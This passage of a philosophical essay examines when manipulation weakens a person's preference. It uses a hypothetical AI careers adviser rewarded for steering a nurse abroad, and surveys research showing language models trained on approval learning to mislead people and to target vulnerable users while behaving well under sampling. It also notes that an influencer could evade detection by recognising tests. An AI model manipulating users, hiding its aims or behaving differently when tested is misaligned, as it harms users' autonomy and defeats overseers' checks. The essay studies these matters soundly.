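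The limit on the sum can separate them, but for the wrong reason, because it penalises Ruth for finding out early what she loves. Suppose the stories move her by one point a month. Her distance from the baseline is then 1 in the first month, 2 in the second and so on up to 12 in the twelfth, which adds up to 78. If the visit takes place in the first month, she is 12 points away for all twelve months, and the sum is 144. A limit of 100 would therefore permit the slow planting through stories and forbid the early visit. If the visit took place in December instead, its sum would be only 12.

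The cap does better if nobody knows how the visit will turn out. Kanwal and Tran compare expected preferences, so if there is only a 0.3 chance that Ruth will love the work, her expected values after the visit are 6.2 for staying and 4.8 for going. That is 3.6 points from where she began, compared with 12 if an attempt to plant the wish is sure to succeed. The cap can therefore favour an open inquiry over a determined attempt to change her mind, but only because the inquiry's result is less predictable. An attempt to plant the wish with a 0.3 chance of success would also score 3.6, and a visit arranged by an adviser that could foresee how much she would love the work would score 12.

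Whether something counts as influence also depends on the baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest that in education the baseline might be a human tutor instead of no intervention. For Ruth, it could be an honest careers adviser who would have suggested the visit. If she was certain to love the work, the visit would then count as no influence. But planting the wish would also count as no influence if the adviser timed it to match, because she would have ended up with the same preferences anyway.

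ParetoUD also compares the system with inaction. By Ruth's initial values, staying scores 8 and going scores 3, so one of her possible selves objects to both changes and ParetoUD forbids them. This protects her from the stories but also keeps her from finding out what she would enjoy. Kanwal and Tran complain that the rule would often recommend doing nothing, and Carroll and colleagues concede that in many settings only inaction satisfies it. Forbidding all contested change may still be reasonable for a system that nobody has grounds to trust, but it would be a poor definition of autonomy because it would rule out changes such as Holt's coming to value raising a child.

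### Training on approval

These models show what a system would have reason to do if it could. Two studies from 2024 tested whether language models learn similar behavior when trained on people's approval.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) studies reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns to produce answers that people, or a program that imitates their judgments, will rate highly. To test whether models learn to mislead people because this reward is imperfect, the researchers also trained a model on a correct one. It earned a reward for a question only if its answer was right, and for a programming task only if its program passed every test. Its answers became more accurate, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell. On the questions, its explanations were often unconvincing, and evaluators tended to say they were unsure. The researchers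 concluded that the ordinary reward had taught models to exploit people's weaknesses and to persuade them even when wrong. The measure's failure is clear here because an answer's correctness doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of it, but nobody has an equivalent answer key for whether Ruth's preference is her own.

Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models directly on feedback from simulated users, such as a thumbs up. The models reliably learned extreme forms of manipulation and deception. When only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving properly with everyone else. That makes the problem hard to find by checking samples. An inspector who looked at conversations with 50 randomly chosen users would have about a 36 per cent chance of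 seeing no vulnerable user.

Designers decide what simulated users approve of, so the experiment could not show whether real people reward such behaviour. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, have since studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the AI assistant made by Anthropic, where two of the four researchers work. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentic to her values, or her actions do not fit those values. Since they could not follow people after a conversation ended, they mostly measured the conversation's potential to have these effects. For example, some users let the assistant write their romantic messages over 50 to 100 exchanges or more, and even choose the emojis and how many hours to wait before sending.

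Severe cases were rare. The most common severe kind, a potential to distort someone's picture of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. But among conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a thumbs up more often than the baseline, for all three kinds of distortion. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a program that predicts which replies people will prefer and supplies the reward in training. Although it was trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, it sometimes gave a higher score to the reply with more potential to disempower.

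The results support part of what Williams and Carroll feared, since approval and autonomy can diverge among real users and training on approval could widen the gap. They do not show that such training did widen it. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential appeared to grow between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether the models, the users or the mix of people giving ratings had changed. They also say the high ratings may reflect a lasting human wish to defer to others. A person who wants to hand over a decision and is pleased with the result may have given up nothing she cares about.

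A few users changed their minds after sending messages the assistant had drafted, and came back to say things like "it wasn't me". If the company had asked them to rate the draft when it appeared, they might have given it a thumbs up. Any test that relies on a person's final preferences has this problem, because its designer has to choose when to ask for them. Kanwal and Tran accept that their endorsement constraint depends on when it is evaluated, and mention checking over a longer period instead. Waiting would help people who regret a message within a day, but it would help less with Ruth, who grows more attached to her new life the longer she lives abroad.

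Her adviser's influence would also be hard to fault under this study's categories. Her beliefs are accurate, she makes her own value judgments, and her move fits what she values. The researchers could object only by finding that those judgments were no longer authentic to her, and for that they would need their own account of authenticity. They describe values as deep guiding principles that each person must discover for herself, but they don't settle how to judge a discovery that an adviser has arranged.

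### Counting manipulative cues

A developer could examine what the system says to people instead of asking them anything. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how well this works in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026). They ran nine studies using Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, on the topics of public policy, investments and health supplements.

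Participants first gave their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read cards that favoured one side. The others talked for at least five exchanges with the model, which had a hidden goal of shifting their opinion in a particular direction. In half of these conversations, the researchers told the model to use specific manipulative cues. In the rest, they gave it only the goal and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and had chances to act on it, such as signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus. They learned at the end that the petitions, funds and supplements were fictitious.

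The researchers used another language model to look for eight cues in the policy conversations, including appeals to fear and guilt, false promises, pressure to conform, and attempts to make people doubt their own perception. At least one cue appeared in 30.3 per cent of replies when the model talking to participants was told to use them, and in 8.8 per cent when it was not. On public policy, participants in both conditions were more likely than the card readers to strengthen or reverse their opinions, but the two conditions did not differ significantly. If the cues were what changed people's minds, opinions should have moved much further in the condition with more of them.

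The other topics gave mixed results. In the investment studies, the instructions to manipulate made people more likely to strengthen an opinion they already leaned towards, but no more likely to reverse one or stake their bonus. In the health studies, the same instructions made reversals more common. People who discussed supplements with the model given only a goal were less likely to strengthen their opinions than people who read the cards. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the health cards, which looked like reviews from a focus group, may have been unusually persuasive.

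Akbulut and colleagues found no consistent association between cues and success. Developers can count cues before exposing the public to a model, so a strong association would have made them a practical warning sign, the researchers say. They still think cues are worth counting because they believe an attempt to subvert someone's reasoning wrongs that person even if it fails. A count of cues may therefore be a fair measure of how a system treats people, but not of how much it influences them.

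Nobody in this study trained a model to avoid the cues, so it is not an experiment on Goodhart's law, but it suggests what such training might achieve. The model that had only a hidden goal was in much the same position as Ruth's adviser, and more than 90 per cent of its replies on public policy contained none of the eight cues. Appeals to fear and guilt were among the cues it used most, so a developer who penalised cues would probably reduce those appeals a great deal. Conversations that contained them tended to change people's minds less often, but this is only a correlation, and the model may have used them with people who were already resisting. If the appeals themselves put people off, a model that learned to drop them would look better on the developer's measure and become more persuasive.

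## Defining manipulation by what the influencer does

A count of manipulative cues already describes the influencer, because it measures how a system talks to people. Several philosophers define manipulation by what the influencer is trying to do or how it chooses its methods. If one of these definitions worked, it could explain why a preference has less authority even though the person who holds it passes every procedural test.

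Suppose Ruth instead had an adviser that chose topics by how useful they would be to her and earned nothing if she went abroad, but by coincidence spent a year saying exactly what the first adviser would have said. Ruth would end up with the same wishes, reasons and memories. If she didn't know how either adviser worked, we couldn't tell from her mind which one she had. Anyone who thinks that only the first adviser did something objectionable therefore has to find the difference in the advisers. Likewise, the only difference between Ernie and Bernie is Diana's plan.

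A definition of this kind applies to the influencer's conduct, so showing that the resulting preference has less authority requires a further argument. An attempt at manipulation can fail and leave the target's preferences unchanged.

### Faults the influencer means to cause

Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulation is an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. Noggle judges whether they fall short by the influencer's own standards. Iago manipulates Othello because he knows that the suspicions he plants are groundless. Someone who told Othello the same things because she believed them would not be manipulating him.

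If Ruth's adviser treats the forty considerations for and against going as equally important, its one-sided selection manipulates her, because the adviser is trying to give her a view of the choice that is lopsided by the adviser's own standards. But the company might train the adviser on material that glorifies working abroad until it ranks almost every reason for going above every reason for staying. The adviser would then make the same selection, and by its own standards it would be drawing Ruth's attention to the right considerations.

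Jason Hanna and others avoid this result by requiring that the fault be real, whatever the influencer thinks. Someone must then decide which considerations really matter to Ruth. An influencer can also get its way without causing any fault. After a good trial visit, for example, Ruth correctly believed that the odds were even. To cover nagging and similar pressure, Noggle's 2025 *Mistake Account* also counts acting against one's own better judgment as a fault, but Ruth did not act against hers.

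Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, objects that people can manipulate others without meaning to cause any fault. For example, some website software tests different designs and automatically keeps whichever sells most. That design may trick customers, even though the site's owner only wanted more sales and never looked at how it worked.

### Influence the target cannot see

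Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum put more weight on concealment. They define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing a person's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how she decides. The influence is covert if she isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. This idea remains common in AI research. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), for example, defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective hidden from her.

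Ruth knows that the adviser influences her, since she asks for its advice, but she doesn't know about its reward or how it picks its topics. Klenk points out that the definition must say what has to stay hidden, which could be the intended outcome, the psychological mechanism or the way the system produced its message. If a hidden outcome is enough, the adviser's influence is covert. It is less clear that the adviser exploits a weakness. Ruth relies on it to tell her what she needs to consider, but people rely on doctors and solicitors in the same way, usually with good reason.

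The adviser could escape this definition by making the facts easy to find. If a page in its settings described the reward, Ruth could easily become aware of the reward, even if she never read the page. The trial visit would work without any concealment.

Plenty of ordinary manipulation is also open. People usually notice when someone is nagging them or trying to make them feel guilty. Klenk describes an estate agent who fills a house with the smell of fresh baking, and a subscription that is tiresome to cancel. The buyers and subscribers may know exactly what is happening, so concealment may be good evidence of manipulation without being essential to it. Klenk adds that defining manipulation as hidden encourages us to teach potential victims to spot it, when it would be more appropriate to regulate the people who do it.

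### Indifference to reasons

Klenk's own account sets two conditions for manipulation. The influence must aim at some goal, which rules out accidents, and the influencer must not have chosen the method in order to reveal reasons to the target. A manipulator may still give good reasons, as in Gorin's examples of people who steer others with sound arguments, but he gives them because they work. The influencer doesn't need a mind, because Klenk allows "aim" to mean the function of a method. If a video site offers a next clip to keep people watching, the function of that offer is not to reveal reasons.

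This definition describes Ruth's adviser better than the previous two, because the adviser chooses topics for their effect on its reward. It also distinguishes the adviser from its twin, which chooses the same words because they would be useful to Ruth.

Klenk suggests detecting indifference by comparing what a system said with what it would have said if it had aimed to reveal reasons. A single evening with Ruth's adviser would tell us little, since an honest adviser might have made any one of its remarks, but a whole year would tell us more. Suppose an honest adviser were equally likely each evening to raise a point for going or one against. If Ruth's adviser raised a point for going on 60 per cent of evenings, it would raise 219 in a year. An honest adviser would raise that many by chance in fewer than one year in 10,000.

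A more capable influencer could escape Klenk's definition of manipulation by partly aiming to reveal reasons. Suppose it writes fifty possible remarks each evening, discards the thirty that would not reveal a real reason to Ruth, and sends whichever of the other twenty is most likely to get her to go abroad. The aim of revealing reasons explains why it sent one of those twenty, and the reward explains why it chose that remark over the other nineteen. Klenk's account would need a rule for how much of the explanation must come from the aim of revealing reasons. If all of it must, a doctor who chooses the most persuasive of several good reasons to stop smoking is manipulating her patient.

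The account may also count too much as manipulation. Klenk agrees that dressing up for a job interview does not look like manipulation, yet few candidates choose a suit to reveal reasons for hiring them. He also sees a risk that all generative AI systems would count as manipulative, because they produce text without regard to whether it is true. We would then be unable to separate legitimate uses from illegitimate ones.

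### Choices a person would endorse with more information

Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, defines manipulation by its effects rather than by the influencer's reasons. A person is in "semi-ideal conditions" for a choice if she has been given all the relevant information available to humanity, for example on the public internet, and enough time to think for a choice of that difficulty. A statement is manipulative if it tends to move her behaviour further from what she would endorse under those conditions. In the simplest case, the statement tends to make her choose an option that she would regard, under semi-ideal conditions, as worse than the one she would have chosen if nobody had said anything.

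The conditions are only semi-ideal because they don't guarantee that she reasons well or draws the right conclusions. Tarsney wants a standard that researchers could apply by giving people the information and the time. A standard based on perfect rationality, or on what is really good for people, would let developers and regulators impose their own values. He thinks AI systems should meet this standard even though we tolerate similar behaviour from human advertisers, because AI systems can produce much more, and perhaps better, persuasion.

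The definition protects Ruth if she would firmly prefer to stay after hearing all forty considerations. Choosing twenty of them to send her abroad is then manipulative, even if each one is true and nobody intended anything. The definition doesn't protect her when the choice is close. If she would find the two options equally good, going is no worse than staying, so the adviser can decide the matter for her without it counting as manipulation. An adviser with the opposite reward could keep her at home, and that wouldn't count as manipulation either.

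When the choice is not close, a capable influencer can still change what Ruth would endorse. Semi-ideal conditions give her information and time but don't change her values. If the adviser has spent months teaching her to value adventure, she may read everything about the post, think about it for as long as she likes, and still endorse going. The adviser's influence would then pass the test because Ruth judged the choice by values the adviser gave her.

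We could avoid this by consulting Ruth's values from January. Tarsney counts linguistic output of any length as a statement, so we could treat the whole year of conversations as one statement and ask what she would have endorsed before it began. This would expose the planted value, but as with Sally and Holt, relying on a person's earlier values would also count against good changes that people did not want beforehand.

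### Intent in systems that may have no minds

Noggle's and Susser's definitions both refer to what the influencer intends, and many people doubt that AI systems intend anything. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests taking the intention from the designers, the product's purpose or its user instead, or replacing intention with foreseeable harm. The definitions could also require a weaker form of intention. Marcia Baron argues that a human manipulator needs only to aim to get someone to do something and be reckless about how, and need not be aware of that aim.

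*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) divides the problem into four axes. The first is incentives. A system has an incentive to change a person if doing so would raise the reward it earns in training. One can check for this by diagramming what affects what and looking for a path from the system's actions to its reward that runs through the person. In the case of Ruth's adviser, its remarks affect her wish to go, her wish affects whether she goes, and her going earns the reward. But a system may never learn to act on such an incentive, and a system without one may still behave manipulatively, for instance because it imitates manipulative text from the internet.

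Intent, the second axis, separates systems that reliably act on an incentive from those that do so by accident. Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. They stress that this definition implies nothing about consciousness or moral status, and does not excuse the designers. One possible sign of intent is that the system changes its methods when the old ones stop working, in a way that maintains its influence.

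Covertness is the degree to which the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her. Asking her is an unreliable way to measure it, because she may misunderstand how the system works, as even its designers may, and because the question itself may lead her to say yes.

Finally, judging harm, like capping influence, requires a baseline of what would otherwise have happened. Ruth's adviser has the incentive, very probably has the intent, and keeps its aim hidden, but it may not have harmed her, because she may be happier abroad than she would have been at home.

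### A causal test of intention

Some researchers have tried to define intention precisely enough to apply it to a machine. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) treats an agent as something that chooses the action with the highest expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Roughly, the agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action not affected that outcome.

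Suppose Ruth's adviser earns 10 points if she goes. With balanced conversation she goes half the time, so it averages 5 points. With slanted conversation she goes 90 per cent of the time, so it averages 9 points, minus 1 for the extra computing, which leaves 8. Slanted conversation also leads her to read more travel books, which we assume don't affect her decision.

| | Balanced | Slanted |
|---|---|---|
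| As things are | 5 | 8 |
| If slanting had no effect on whether she goes | 5 | 4 |
| If slanting had no effect on her reading | 5 | 8 |

The adviser chooses to slant the conversation, but would not if slanting it had no effect on whether she goes abroad, so it intends her to go. It would slant the conversation even if she did not read more as a result, so her extra reading is only a side effect. If the books persuaded her to go, removing the effect on her reading would also remove the effect on her decision, and the adviser would intend both. By the same reasoning, it intends to change her wishes if that is how it gets her to go.

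Ward and colleagues propose a more exact version in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024). An agent intends to cause an outcome if that outcome was its reason for choosing its policy. Ruth's adviser, for example, would have no reason to slant the conversation if she would go just as often after a balanced one. They also identify a fault in how Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define the intention to bring about a particular outcome. In their example, a recommendation algorithm gets people to watch videos, but its best outcome is for the user to fall asleep, which it cannot influence. Under the earlier definition, whether the algorithm intends the user to watch depends on whether he falls asleep, because only then does it get the best possible result. Ward and colleagues' definition requires only that his watching was a reason for the algorithm's choice.

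To apply either definition, we need to know what the system values and what it expects to happen. The company's records would show how the adviser earns its reward, but a language model's picture of the world is often implicit and hard to determine, as Carroll and colleagues point out. Even a perfect test of intention would not be enough to identify manipulation, because a friend who praised the hospital in the hope that Ruth would go would also intend to influence her.

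### Judging a system by its behaviour alone

Tarsney argues that we should not wait for agreement about AI minds, because a system that can persuade voters to support an authoritarian, or persuade its operators to connect it to other computers, is dangerous "regardless of what's going on inside its head". Looking for a human intention does not always help either, since a campaign might send thousands of messages written by a language model without anyone on the staff knowing that some are misleading. He thinks treating a system "as if" it had intentions brings back most of the difficulty, because its behaviour may push people in a consistent direction without fitting any coherent set of aims.

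The strongest recent objections concern deception, but they apply to manipulation too. Thormann, in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, a work in progress from 2026, argues that behavioural definitions fail to separate deception from honest mistakes. Suppose internet forums wrongly claim that there is an official seahorse emoji, and a language model trained on them comes to represent this as true. It tells a user that the emoji exists and links to a forum. Tarsney's definition counts the statement as deceptive, because the user would not believe it if she had all the available information. Yet the statement matches what the model represents as true, as far as it represents anything. By the same definition, an honest careers adviser manipulates Ruth if he relies on an out-of-date salary table and talks her into a job she would otherwise have refused.

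Tarsney could accept this result, since he wants a standard that protects people from misleading output, and Ruth needs protection from the wrong salary table as well. But the objection matters if manipulation is supposed to explain why a preference has less authority. We normally treat a decision based on an honest mistake as poorly informed but still the person's own.

Thormann also argues that behavioural definitions give researchers little idea what to look for inside a model, which is a problem because a skilled deceiver may behave just like an honest system. He instead defines deception using simplified versions of belief and desire, which are states that together produce behaviour that satisfies the desire if the belief is true, and that can combine with other such states to produce different behaviour. Even a thermostat has them in a very limited form. A system strategically deceives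 someone if it causes her to believe a false claim, itself represents the claim as false, and acts on a desire that she believe it and a belief that the action will make her believe it. Researchers have found signs that language models represent what other agents believe, but Thormann concedes that nobody has yet shown that these representations cause deceptive answers.

This definition does not cover Ruth's adviser, which never tells her anything false. Replacing the false belief in the definition with a wish to go abroad would cover the adviser, but it would also cover the friend who praised the hospital.

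Tests of current systems tend to mix the two approaches. In *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026), 13 language models advised a simulated user over four turns in each of 1,000 scenarios, and another model scored the conversations for 15 manipulative strategies. The judge read the advisers' written reasoning as well as their replies to identify hidden strategic aims. Four models averaged more than 30 points out of a possible 150. Higher scores were associated with less resistance from the simulated user, but versions of GPT-4o both played the user and judged the conversations, so this is weak evidence about people. The two forms of outright gaslighting on the list never appeared. An adviser that made only true and relevant remarks would probably score low unless its written reasoning revealed a manipulative aim.

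### Objective or effect in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act considers both intention and effect. Article 5(1)(a), which has applied since February 2025, prohibits AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only if the techniques have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The techniques must also lead someone to make a decision she would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

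The word "purposefully" seems to require an intention, while "or the effect" seems to make one unnecessary. Before legislators had settled the final text, *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) proposed identifying purposeful techniques by a system's incentives, intent and covertness, to exclude systems that manipulate people only incidentally. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 give more weight to effects. Under them, the ban can apply even if neither the provider nor the deployer intended to manipulate anyone, for example when a system has learned manipulative techniques in training. The guidelines distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is open about its aims and leaves people able to judge for themselves.

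A regulator might well decide that hiding the reward and choosing the topics had impaired Ruth's ability to make an informed decision, and the effect on that decision is plain. It would be harder to show significant harm, which the law also requires. Ruth likes her job and the country she lives in, so the adviser that sent her there has probably not broken the law.

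## Whether the preference follows the influencer's goal

An influencer's motives are distinct from its power over people. Suppose a clumsy adviser earns a reward whenever a nurse goes abroad and tries every trick it can find, but the nurses who use it go abroad no more often than other nurses. It has the same goal as Ruth's adviser but controls nobody. A kind adviser that was sure every nurse would be happier abroad, and knew how to get them to go, might control nearly everyone who used it.

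Several philosophers think this kind of control is what undermines freedom in manipulation cases. De Marco and Cyr call these views manipulator-focused because they locate the problem in a person's subjection to another agent's will. Subjection is a relation between two parties, so we have to ask whether what Ruth wants depends on what her adviser is trying to make her want. We can't answer that by examining only Ruth's mind, which might be the same if the adviser had only wanted to be useful, or only the adviser's motives, which might have had no effect on her.

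### Correcting someone who strays

Gideon Yaffe's version from 2003, which De Marco and Cyr quote at length, begins with a man whom a captor has kept in a dark room since early childhood to make him so docile that he will never try to overthrow a certain monarch. Yaffe compares this prisoner with a man who goes through the same confinement and conditioning by bad luck and becomes just as docile. If the unlucky man had started to become rebellious, he would have become a different person, whereas the captor would have intervened to make the prisoner docile again. Yaffe says that the captor "tracks" the result he wants, and that for his victim "fewer lives are available".

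Tracking takes more than determination. In one variation, the monarch is desperate to prevent a rescue but cannot control the servants who would have to stop it, and Yaffe thinks such a monarch does not undermine the prisoner's freedom. Yaffe also thinks tracking doesn't require an intention, so his account is easier to apply to AI systems than definitions of manipulation that do. Ruth's adviser clearly tracks her wish to go. If she had started to look forward to a promotion at home, the adviser would soon have found something true and appealing to tell her about the post abroad. An adviser whose only goal was to be useful would have helped her prepare for the promotion interview.

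Garnett thinks Yaffe is almost right but objects to his claim that manipulators take away options. People don't usually choose their motives, so a motive that Ruth might have developed was never one of her options. In Garnett's view, what matters is that the manipulator made her less likely to develop it.

### Degrees of subjection

People constantly get each other to do things without controlling each other, so Garnett needs to say when another person's will is foreign to one's own. Under his conformity of wills condition, an influencer does not subject Ruth to a foreign will if she can understand what it is trying to get her to do and by what means, and would not repudiate the attempt if she knew about it. Most people want to act on good reasons, so they don't object when a friend offers some. Many are also happy for charities to appeal to their emotions. But a religious fundamentalist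 may care more about keeping her faith than about the evidence. If someone forced her to listen to arguments for atheism, Garnett would say that this person had subjected her to a foreign will, however rational the arguments were.

This condition resembles Christman's first test, and the adviser might try to get round it in the same way, by persuading Ruth during the year that every adviser has some interest in the outcome. Garnett answers this by requiring that her failure to object not itself result from subjection to a foreign will. We would have to ask whether Ruth would have repudiated the attempt to make her so tolerant. If the adviser had prepared her for that question too, we would ask the same about that preparation, and so on back to the attitudes she had before they met. Relying on those attitudes is less of a problem here than in Holt's case, because Ruth can object to this adviser's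 attempt to steer her without objecting to every change in what she values.

When someone would repudiate an attempt to influence her, Garnett measures her subjection by how strongly she would repudiate it, how much it raises the probability that she does what the influencer intends, and how specific that intention is. Getting someone to stay in her room subjects her more than getting her to stay in the country. Similarly, Ruth would be less subject to an adviser that was rewarded whenever she changed jobs than to one that was rewarded only if she took a particular post at a particular hospital.

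By this measure, pupils at Indoctrination High are more subject to their teachers than pupils at Enlightened College, because the teachers aim at a definite list of beliefs and the pupils' closed minds make the teachers very likely to succeed. Garnett thinks people need enough independence from their teachers to live well, but not complete independence. He suggests that we distinguish education from indoctrination partly to mark that threshold.

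Independence from others is also different from reasoning well. Garnett imagines a teacher who gives her pupils brain implants that generate beliefs at random. She has very little control over what they will do later, but they can hardly think. A strong predictor, by contrast, could control its pupils without making their minds rigid. Ruth's freedom to change her mind is therefore poor evidence that she was independent of the adviser, which could predict some of the changes and respond to the rest.

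### Finding the source of an action

In 2017 Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias put a similar idea in causal terms. They began with the theory that one thing causes another if changing the first would change the second when nothing else that affects the result is changed. Any action has many causes in this sense, so they looked for the one most reliably connected with it.

Tierney and Glick's *Desperately Seeking Sourcehood* distinguishes two ways a causal connection can be dependable. A connection is reliable if changes in the cause predict changes in the result. You can predict where a world-class darts player's dart will land from the target she chooses, but you can predict very little from a beginner's choice. A connection is stable if it holds in many different circumstances. A shot in the leg may kill someone if no doctor is nearby, but a shot in the heart is a more stable cause of death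 because a doctor would be less likely to save the victim. Deery and Nahmias call the most dependable cause of an action its "causal source", and hold that a person is fully free only if that source lies in her own psychology.

They apply this to Diana's control of Ernie, who in their version is about to steal a wallet. If his sister sent a message saying she had landed on Mars, he might be so proud that he forgot the wallet. Diana would have foreseen the message and planned around it, so her decision predicts the theft in circumstances where his does not. Ruth's adviser is much less powerful, since her mother's serious illness would have defeated it, but it could deal with smaller upsets. Suppose Ruth decides in March to go, then quarrels with the new hospital about her starting date. On her own she might drop the idea, but the adviser would spend the week reminding her what she liked about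 the hospital.

Torek adds in *How Manipulation Arguments Mischaracterize Determinism* that Diana's control does not depend on the details of Ernie's deliberation, because she could have used other motives to get the same result. Ruth's adviser has some of this flexibility, since it would have talked about pay if she had cared more about money than adventure.

Nobody could plan such control perfectly in advance. In *Why the Manipulation Argument Fails*, Deery and Nahmias imagine a row of 5,000 dominoes timed to light a New Year sign after 500 seconds. As the first domino falls, a solar flare leaves the sun, and its radiation reaches Earth just in time to disable the switch. Whoever set up the dominoes could not have known the flare was coming, because information cannot travel faster than light. But steering doesn't require perfect prediction, as we saw.

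The idea of a single source is harder to defend. Tierney and Glick describe a mafia boss who hires an assassin to kill an enemy. The assassin chooses the day and the method, so her decision is the more reliable guide to how the murder happens. The boss's decision is more stable, because he would hire someone else if she failed. Under the 2017 definition, neither decision is the source, so neither person can be responsible for the murder, which is hard to believe. Similarly, Ruth chooses her flat and the date of her flight, while her adviser keeps her set on going. It seems better to ask how far her conclusion depends on the adviser's goal than to look for one source.

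This change creates a problem, as Tierney and Glick point out. If we score each cause separately, a manipulated person's decision is as much a source of her action as an ordinary person's decision is of his. A proceduralist can say the same about Ruth, whose deliberation did as much to settle the matter as anyone's does. Anyone who thinks that steering weakens the authority of her preference therefore has to argue that it matters how much influence someone else's goal had, since she contributed no less than usual.

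### Reversing the goal

These accounts suggest a practical test, which is whether reversing the influencer's goal also reverses the conclusion the person endorses. Similarly, De Marco and Cyr report that, for Marcela Herdova, one mark of being another person's tool is that you would have done or thought something else if that person had wanted you to.

In a hypothetical case, three large groups of nurses face Ruth's choice, and each group has a different adviser. The post would suit half the nurses in each group. Nearly every nurse, whether she goes or stays, approves of her decision and can defend it. The table gives invented figures for the percentage who go.

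| What earns the adviser its reward | Post suits her | Post does not suit her | All nurses |
|---|---|---|---|
| She goes | 95 | 85 | 90 |
| She stays | 25 | 15 | 20 |
| Its advice is accurate | 85 | 15 | 50 |

When going earns the reward, 90 per cent of the nurses go, and when staying earns it, 20 per cent go. Both groups would do well on a test of endorsement. Their choices even depend a little on the facts, since nurses whom the post suits are 10 points more likely to go, but switching the reward makes a difference of 70 points. With the accurate adviser, nurses whom the post suits are 70 points more likely to go. This adviser has no preferred outcome to reverse, but we could change which outcome makes money for the company. If the adviser cares only about accuracy, half the nurses will go in either case.

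The test has to reverse an aim that favours one conclusion over another. Rewarding the adviser for misleading people instead of for accuracy would change the nurses' conclusions, just as replacing a teacher with a liar would change pupils' conclusions. But this would not show that the accurate adviser had controlled the nurses. As Garnett's remarks on specificity suggest, someone who wants Ruth to believe whatever is true does not have a particular conclusion in mind for her.

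A capable adviser could pass the procedural tests by giving Ruth whatever attitudes they required. That would not help it pass this test, which measures how much her conclusion depends on the adviser's reward. To pass, the adviser would have to reduce that dependence.

An influencer might still escape detection by behaving well whenever it recognised a test, or by steering something nobody was measuring, such as whether Ruth bought the company's insurance. It could also steer only a few people, as Williams and Carroll's models did when they manipulated the 2 per cent of simulated users who were vulnerable. If an adviser controlled only 2 per cent of nurses, the gap would be 2 points. Researchers would need about 10,000 nurses in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, whereas a gap of 70 points would be obvious in groups of twenty.

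### From a group to one nurse

Ruth cannot run this test, because she cannot live through the year twice. Someone with access to the system could send Ruth's messages to a copy trained on the opposite reward and compare its replies with the ones she received. This would show how much the advice depended on the reward, but not how she would have responded to different advice.

Researchers could test this by randomly assigning nurses to advisers with opposite rewards. Steering people's careers for an experiment would be hard to justify, so they might study less important choices. Or they could wait until a company changed its reward for its own reasons and compare users before and after, though other things might have changed in the meantime.

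Even a well-run experiment measures effects on groups directly, while effects on individuals have to be inferred. Suppose each nurse would respond to each adviser in one definite way. Of 100 nurses whose adviser favours going, 90 go and 10 stay. If the adviser had favoured staying, 20 of the same 100 would have gone. At most 10 of those 20 could be among the nurses who stayed, so between 10 and 20 of the 90 who went would have gone with either adviser. The other 70 to 80 would have stayed if their adviser had favoured staying.

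If we knew nothing else that set Ruth apart, the chance that her conclusion followed the adviser's goal would be between 78 and 89 per cent, which is a good reason to look into her case. But 10 to 20 of the 90 would have reached the same conclusion with either adviser, and the test gives no reason to think their preferences have less authority.

### Storms, dead manipulators and idle ones

De Marco and Cyr test manipulator-focused views against cases where the manipulator is missing, dead or idle. In one case, an electromagnetic storm changes Natalie's values, so there is no manipulator whose goal could be reversed.

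Defenders of these views often accept that Natalie is not subject to anyone's will. They can add that her preference may still lack authority because the storm bypassed her judgment. Ruth assessed what she heard but followed another's goal, while Sally's judgment was bypassed and she also followed another's goal. This seems the best reply, but it means accepting that subjection to another's will cannot explain every case.

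If tracking means watching someone and standing ready to correct her, Yaffe's account has trouble with manipulators who die. Sally would seem no freer if the psychologists who changed her values had died as soon as they finished. Yaffe's account could count corrections built into the plan as tracking, but the goal-reversal test doesn't need this addition. If the psychologists had wanted Sally to bake George a pie, they would have given her different values, and their deaths would not have changed the result. Similarly, if the company had deleted Ruth's adviser the day before she resigned, her conclusion would still have depended on the adviser's reward.

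Manipulators who never act are a more serious problem for the test. In a well-known kind of case that Frankfurt devised, a neuroscientist secretly monitors a man, Frank, and will make him choose a certain option if he is about to choose anything else. Frank chooses that option by himself, so the neuroscientist never acts. Many philosophers conclude that Frank is responsible for his choice. Yet if the neuroscientist had wanted a different choice, Frank would have made that one instead, so the test wrongly suggests that the neuroscientist controlled what Frank chose.

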